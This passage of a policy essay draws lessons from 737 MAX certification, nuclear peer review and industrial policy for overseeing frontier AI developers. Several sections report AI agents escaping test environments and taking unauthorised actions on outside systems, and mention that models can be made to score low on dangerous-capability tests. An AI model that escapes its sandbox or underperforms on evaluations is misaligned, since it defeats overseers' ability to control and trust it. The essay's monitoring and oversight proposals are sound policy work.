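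The program's design made this more likely. Under the older system, a designee dealt regularly with a particular FAA engineer. After 2005, Boeing's managers and advisers came between them. This saved the FAA time because its engineers had fewer questions to answer, but it also meant that a worried designee normally went to other Boeing employees. Information also got lost inside the FAA, where flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS but certification engineers did not. With more engineers, the FAA would have had time to ask more questions, but they would still have had to guess that an unfavourable simulator test existed in order to ask about it.

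Designees were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international review also found signs of undue pressure on designees, according to Insurance Journal (2019), so this conclusion doesn't depend on the Democratic staff's judgement.

The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance on protecting the 787 from lightning. In an FAA survey, 56% of certification staff who responded thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the employees invited to take the wider survey replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

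The designee who raised concerns in June 2016 had the relevant expertise and information, but Boeing's test pilots discounted the warning. They may have felt pressure to keep to the schedule, or believed that pilots could cope. Either way, a report to the FAA would have let engineers without a stake in the schedule consider the concern.

Even information and expertise together didn't prevent the second crash. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause about 15 accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected it, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. That averages to one accident every few years over several decades, which may have made it seem safe to let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13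 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

### The reforms, and what Boeing got back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move a plane's controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in who can serve as a designee. The disclosure duty addresses the worst failure in the MAX case, because Boeing would now have to explain a system like MCAS even if no official asked about it.

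Later changes gave designees more protection. Since September 2022, FAA policy has required companies to investigate alleged interference with designees and report the results, and has let designees speak to FAA officials at any time, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. An expert panel required by the 2020 law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

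Pressure can continue after the rules change, however. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same issue that had worried Boeing's own pilot in 2012.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing MAX in flight. The FAA capped production of the MAX and later sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for alleged safety violations from around the time of the blowout, according to Fortune (2025). The production cap is a much stronger penalty than the fines, since Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or $3.1 million about every 80 minutes.

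The FAA could also take back delegated work. It stopped Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. Boeing could still sell planes, but an FAA inspector had to approve each one. In 2023 FAA officials tried to restore Boeing's authority to certify 787s, and the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and were relying on three inspections, according to the aviation blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

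The next attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality in both sets of weeks. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes again (FAA, 2026). Alternating weeks takes little extra work and tests whether a company's checks are as good as the regulator's. But Boeing knew it was being tested, so the results are better evidence of how well its inspectors can work than of how well they will work in five years.

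It also provides little evidence about the risk of another design flaw like MCAS. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished plane matches its approved design. The approved design of the planes that crashed was itself dangerous, so checking each plane against it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Boeing still can't approve the designs of its next two MAX models by itself, but it keeps its wider delegation program, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

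### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, the companies recognised that what any one of them did affected them all. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

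INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who watch the operators work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers.

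Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies jointly own, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Since the members pay for each other's accidents, they have a reason to want strict inspections of each other's plants. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as a form of self-regulation through peer review, with authority to press individual members to change.

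The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of that authority. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top two executives soon left. Peer pressure helped remove them, but only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

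The NRC has kept its own inspectors. In 1991 the GAO found no evidence that the NRC, which could read INPO's evaluations, was using them in place of its own inspections. The NRC had sometimes decided not to warn the industry about a safety problem because INPO had already done so. That avoided duplication, but it meant the public might not see a warning.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits INPO along with a strong regulator, a better safety culture and a change in how the NRC ranks risks. Many plants also changed owners during those years. Every American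 plant belongs to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison.

Critics object to the secrecy because people who live near a reactor can't find out whether INPO considers it one of the worst in the country, and outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient. INPO's defenders reply that operators would admit fewer mistakes if what they said could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and that a campaign group had sued to see. Some old evaluations have become public. The NRC (2020) lists reports on the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants from 1982 and 1983 among documents released after a freedom-of-information request.

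The argument for confidentiality is strongest for what individual employees tell inspectors and weaker for a plant's overall rating, which INPO could publish without identifying anyone who spoke to it. Secrecy is easier to accept in nuclear power than it would be elsewhere, because the NRC publishes its own inspection findings.

### What AI lacks

Aviation and nuclear power have agreed standards. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to respond, so anyone who saw Boeing's ten-second test result could tell that something was wrong. When AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability, no rule defined an acceptable result, so an AI company employee who wanted to report a failure to the government would first have to persuade people that the result was a failure.

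Standards can also be out of date. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The FAA's principle of delegating familiar work and keeping new work is still sound, but it would leave little to delegate in frontier AI, where dangerous abilities are usually new. A government could let developers run established tests and check a sample of the results itself. It should keep the testing of new abilities for its own staff or for evaluators the developer doesn't control.

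Aviation and nuclear power have much better records of past failures than frontier AI does. By 2019, American airlines had gone about a decade with one passenger death in 90 million flights, so two crashes of a new aircraft model within five months stood out immediately. Frontier AI developers replace their models every few months or weeks, and the next model may fail in different ways. The summer's escapes from test environments are the beginning of a useful record, but the US government still depends on companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

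A nuclear plant or an aircraft maker also needs a licence that the government can withdraw. The FAA could slow Boeing's deliveries without closing the company, and the NRC could shut one plant and let the others keep running. The American AI testing center has no certificate to withhold, and the EU has not yet used its power to take an AI model off the market.

INPO would be particularly hard to copy. In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a plant, whereas an AI developer would be showing its methods to a competitor. The developers' Frontier Model Forum shares warnings but doesn't inspect or rate its members. AI developers also have no joint insurer, and one company might gain customers from a rival's accident. Their interests would be closer to those of nuclear operators if they expected one serious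 accident to bring restrictions on all of them.

The MAX's lesson about information applies even without these conditions. A developer's staff should have to report a worrying result even if the model has passed every required test, and should be able to do so without going through their managers. Congress could require this of AI companies before anyone agrees on what counts as a safe model. The government evaluators that some lawmakers want to place inside the companies would be a second route for such results to reach the government, as long as they could see tests that the company did not plan to publish.

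## Do industrial-policy methods work when firms hold the expertise?

One objection to using postwar Japan or South Korea as a model for AI safety is that officials can't steer companies that know more than they do. Japanese officials could at least look at foreign steel mills to see what an efficient one was like. No country has a demonstrably safe frontier model for the others to copy, and most of the people who understand the existing models work for the companies that sell them.

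In *Industrial Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (2004), the economist Dani Rodrik accepts that governments usually know less than firms and "may not even know what it is they do not know". But firms don't know in advance which new products will succeed either. Nobody could be sure that growing cut flowers in Colombia would be profitable until someone tried it. An entrepreneur who tries something new bears the whole loss if it fails and is soon copied if it succeeds, so too few people try. A government can help with this problem even if it knows less than firms do.

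Rodrik therefore describes good policy as a process of discovery. Officials and companies meet regularly, companies explain what stops them investing, and officials offer help with conditions attached. He once compared six export subsidy programmes and found that the most effective were in places such as Brazil and South Korea, where officials dealt closely with the exporters they subsidised. He was surprised that these weren't the programmes with the clearest rules.

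Much of this applies to AI. Developers learned of nearly all of the summer's escapes only afterwards, so they don't have a finished answer to give officials. But Rodrik also expects failures, and thinks a government that makes no mistakes isn't trying hard enough. At Fundación Chile, a public agency, one success in salmon farming could pay for many failed projects. In AI safety, a hundred uneventful releases wouldn't make up for one model that helped someone start a pandemic. Officials and companies can learn by trial and error from small failures, such as an agent that gets out of a test and does no harm, but the largest failures would do too much harm for them to learn that way.

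### When the secret is a hazard

A company that wants a subsidy has to tell officials what it needs, and it may exaggerate. But a company that has found a danger in its own model has a reason to keep quiet, because officials might delay the release.

Suppose disclosing a bad test result would delay a launch by a month and cost the developer $500 million. If a concealed result has a 20% chance of coming out, concealment is more profitable unless the penalty exceeds $2.5 billion. The EU's highest fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, reaches that amount only for companies with turnover above about $83 billion. If whistleblowers or evaluators inside the company raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty of about $830 million would be enough. Officials can also make disclosure less costly, for example by promising companies that report problems promptly a chance to fix them before officials consider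 blocking the model.

Some of a company's employees may want officials to know about safety problems. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes mine safety directors who took government inspectors aside, told them that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and asked them to insist on it. Friendly inspectors who used persuasion got more information than tough enforcers did. At Boeing, by contrast, worries about the 737 MAX never reached the regulator. Rodrik's reply therefore applies better to a developer's safety researchers than to its executives.

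### How officials come to side with companies

The close contact with firms that produces this information can also lead to capture. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation, which the government then runs mainly for their benefit. An industry can seek four things from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Barriers are often worth more to it than money, because new competitors would claim a share of any subsidy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, was created in 1938 and had not allowed a new major airline by the time Stigler wrote.

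Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers had many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. But a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so not all of this is evidence of capture.

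Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify it with the idea. An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler's central claim goes too far, but the claim is still a useful warning for AI. A developer that keeps its weights secret would gain from a ban on publishing weights whether or not the ban made anyone safer.

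Regulators can also be captured without anybody pursuing money. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that American financial regulators came to believe that what banks wanted was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak proposes that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Before the crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed. In return, it got new oversight powers but hardly used them. An AI regulator that accepted developers' own test results in exchange for the right to check them could likewise end up hardly using that right.

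In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that this kind of influence is hard to prove, since any decision has many possible causes. In AI, the direction of the influence is also uncertain. Testers who used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic may trust those companies too much, but they may also share their former colleagues' fears about losing control of AI.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain that capture is hard to avoid because the conditions that encourage regulators to cooperate with companies also encourage capture. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that they cooperated more when they oversaw only a few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and employed many inspectors who had worked in the industry. Much of this is also true of frontier AI testing. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating inspectors, also make cooperation harder.

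Ayres and Braithwaite use a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz to show what is at stake:

| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons removed, costs company $2 million | 125 tons removed, costs company $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons removed, costs company $1 million | 75 tons removed, costs company $3 million |

Both sides do better when the company cooperates with a lenient regulator than when it evades a strict one. But each can gain in the short run by betraying the other. If both sides retaliate when betrayed, cooperation lasts with these payoffs only when each gives the next round more than half the weight of the current one. That weight depends partly on how likely another round is. AI developers release models so often that another round seems certain, which should help. But a developer that expects to build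 superintelligence within two years may not expect to need the regulator's goodwill for long.

### Letting outsiders in

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which gives an outside group the right to see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and go to court if the regulator fails to act. In workplace safety, this group is usually a trade union. The group can have its own interests at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest, for example, that car rental firms could help enforce car-quality rules. For AI hacking, banks and hospitals would be good candidates because lenient regulation would hurt them. They would need staff with security clearances, since a leaked test report could help attackers.

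AI safety groups would also need money. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism fails when the weaker party has no power or information of its own. In *Tripartism* (1991), they describe an Australian consumer federation that could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked some of the other committees for drafts and minutes, so that they knew it might step in. An AI safety group with a few technical staff could do the same.

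Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. Outside groups can have their own agendas, and companies can capture them too. These risks are a good reason to let several groups compete for the seat and to exclude any that depend on developers' money.

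### When neither side knows the answer

Even an honest outsider with all three rights might not know how to contain an AI agent. Charles Sabel, Jonathan Zeitlin and David Victor use the term "experimentalist governance" for making policy on problems that neither officials nor companies know how to solve. Rodrik, who draws on Sabel's work, contrasts this approach with the usual model, in which the government knows what it wants and designs incentives to get it.

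Under experimentalist governance, officials and companies agree on a broad, provisional goal. Each company chooses how to meet the goal but must report results that others can compare. Officials and other companies review the results, and everyone revises the goal and the methods. A company that refuses to take part faces a default rule harsh enough to make cooperation more attractive. Sabel and Victor point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals before anyone had substitutes for all their uses. Committees of industry and government experts then worked through the uses one by one.

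This method would suit the problem of AI agents escaping their test environments, because several escapes have already happened and nobody yet knows the best way to prevent them. The EU's AI Office could start with a provisional goal that no agent under test acts on an outside system, and that the company detects any breach within an hour. To meet this goal, one developer might cut off internet access, while another might use a second model to monitor the agents.

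Each developer would report its escapes and near misses, along with the number of test runs. Without that number, a company that tested a lot would look worse than one that tested little. In AISI's incident in July, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, a company with no escapes in 122 runs could be 95% confident only that its true rate was below about 2.4%. It would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to be equally confident that the rate was below one in a thousand.

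A company might also report few escapes because it wasn't looking hard. To check, reviewers could secretly leave a gap in a test environment, put a harmless decoy behind it, and see whether the company noticed an agent going through. Every three months, engineers from the developers and AISI could compare results. If cutting off the internet prevented escapes without spoiling the tests, it could become the minimum standard, and the group could move on to agents that companies use internally. A developer that refused to report could lose the right to run hacking tests outside an offline facility that officials had inspected.

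The EU is closest to being able to do this, because it can already compel companies to answer questions. But it might need a new law for the default rule, and it isn't settled whether the AI Act covers tests before release. In the United States, companies still don't have to report escapes. The method is also much less useful against biological weapons, because people can't wait to learn from a series of small failures.

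### Could officials use AI to catch up?

AI could make up for some of the government's shortage of staff. Forethought suggests that NIST could use it to test new systems quickly, and that other agencies could use it to monitor compliance. AI agents could also help to build simulated networks. This might save a lot of time, since AISI took five months to build one such network, Zero Energy. Agents could also read the long records of what a model did during a test and flag passages for a person to check.

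Using AI would do little about the shortage of access, because AI cannot read test results that a company withholds. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a formal model of this situation, in which the company has the knowledge and the regulator can learn only by monitoring the company's efforts to regulate itself. AI would let officials monitor more of those efforts, but only the ones they had access to.

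It would also make officials more dependent on the companies they oversee, which sell the best tools. Forethought warns that growing reliance on AI could weaken oversight of AI companies, especially if only a few of those companies remain. A supplier could cut off access during a dispute, or its model might rate the supplier's other models too leniently. Developers that keep their strongest models for internal use would still have better tools than the officials checking them.

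Some precautions would be fairly cheap. An agency could use one developer's model to check another's, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, though it would probably be several months behind the frontier. The agency could also plant known faults in the test records and count how many the AI catches. Forethought suggests separating decisions about buying AI from decisions about regulating it, so that officials who need a good contract don't also have to decide whether to punish the supplier. With these precautions, AI would probably narrow the gap in staff time, but the agency would still need people who could check a sample of the AI's work by hand.

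### Something to give or withhold

The Japanese and South Korean cases and Rodrik's advice suggest five conditions for success. The first is that the state has something companies want or fear losing. Rodrik notes in *Normalizing Industrial Policy* (2008) that Latin American governments, unlike East Asian ones, supported firms generously but did little to discipline them, which kept many unproductive firms alive.

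The penalties also need to vary in severity. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of penalties that rises from persuasion through warning letters and fines to the loss of a licence. A regulator that can only revoke licences often can't use that power, because it is too drastic for most offences. American officials had almost nothing between voluntary testing and the export controls that took Fable offline for 19 days.

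The EU meets this condition best, since its powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the market. China also meets it, through filings and control over scarce computing power, if its leaders choose to use these tools against severe risks. The United States has plenty of power but needs milder penalties. Britain can offer AISI's help but can't threaten much.

### A measure that companies can't easily game

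South Korean firms could score well only by exporting goods. An AI developer may want its model to score low on a test of dangerous skills, which is much easier to arrange than export sales. Evaluators can make cheating harder by running their own private tests on a version of the model without safeguards, but these tests still show only the minimum the model can do.

Narrower measures are harder to fake. Officials could count how many planted escapes a company notices, how quickly it fixes weaknesses that outsiders report, and what share of its incidents it discovers first. Rodrik's advice to set the criteria in advance applies here, because people tend to lower their expectations when a project goes badly.

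No government has a good measure of whether a model is safe overall. Britain and the United States have the technical skill to measure some aspects of safety, and the EU has the legal right to do so.

### Officials with secure careers

The South Korean officials Evans studied could expect long, rewarding careers in their ministry. The American testing center has lost two directors in four months, and the EU can offer many specialists only temporary contracts. Chinese officials have long careers, but local leaders have a stake in business growth.

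Permanent jobs alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an expert's knowledge of frontier models can go out of date within months. An agency could sensibly combine a permanent core staff who decide what to publish with specialists on loan who never judge a recent employer. Rodrik also suggests treating agencies more like central banks, which have public targets and must explain when they miss them. AISI could have a target of testing every major model before release, and would have to explain publicly why it missed a model such as Mythos 5.1.

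Britain could meet this condition within a few years if it used some of AISI's new money for permanent posts. The American center probably can't until Congress gives it a secure legal basis. The EU would have to change how it hires specialists.

### Several companies to compare

Governments can already meet this condition better than the other conditions. The American center has agreements with five developers, and the EU can put the same questions to all of them and to Chinese companies. AISI can also compare competing models if the companies let it. China has many developers to compare, while Japan and South Korea have far fewer near the frontier.

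Comparing companies' accounts works best when their interests conflict, as they did for Japan's coal mines and steelmakers. AI developers compete for customers, but they all benefit from light regulation and may share blind spots. A company may also exaggerate a competitor's problem. Officials should test such claims on several models, and ask customers and security researchers as well as developers. They could also compare companies without naming them, as SEMATECH did.

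### Support that can end

Rodrik recommends that government support expire unless a review recommends renewing it. A failing programme is more likely to end under this rule than under a promise to review it in a few years, because officials have to act to keep the support going. Governments could apply the rule to the privileges they give AI developers, such as permission to run their own official tests or lighter treatment for signing the EU's code. Each privilege could expire after a year, or when the company releases a much more capable model.

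South Korea dropped two of its model-building teams, showing that it can withdraw support, but those teams depended on the government for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on governments much less, and governments increasingly use the two companies' models.

Most governments could meet this condition for privileges by setting expiry dates at the start. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and ministries use every day would be harder, unless they had already tested a replacement. No government can recall a model once the developer has published its weights, so any review has to come before publication.
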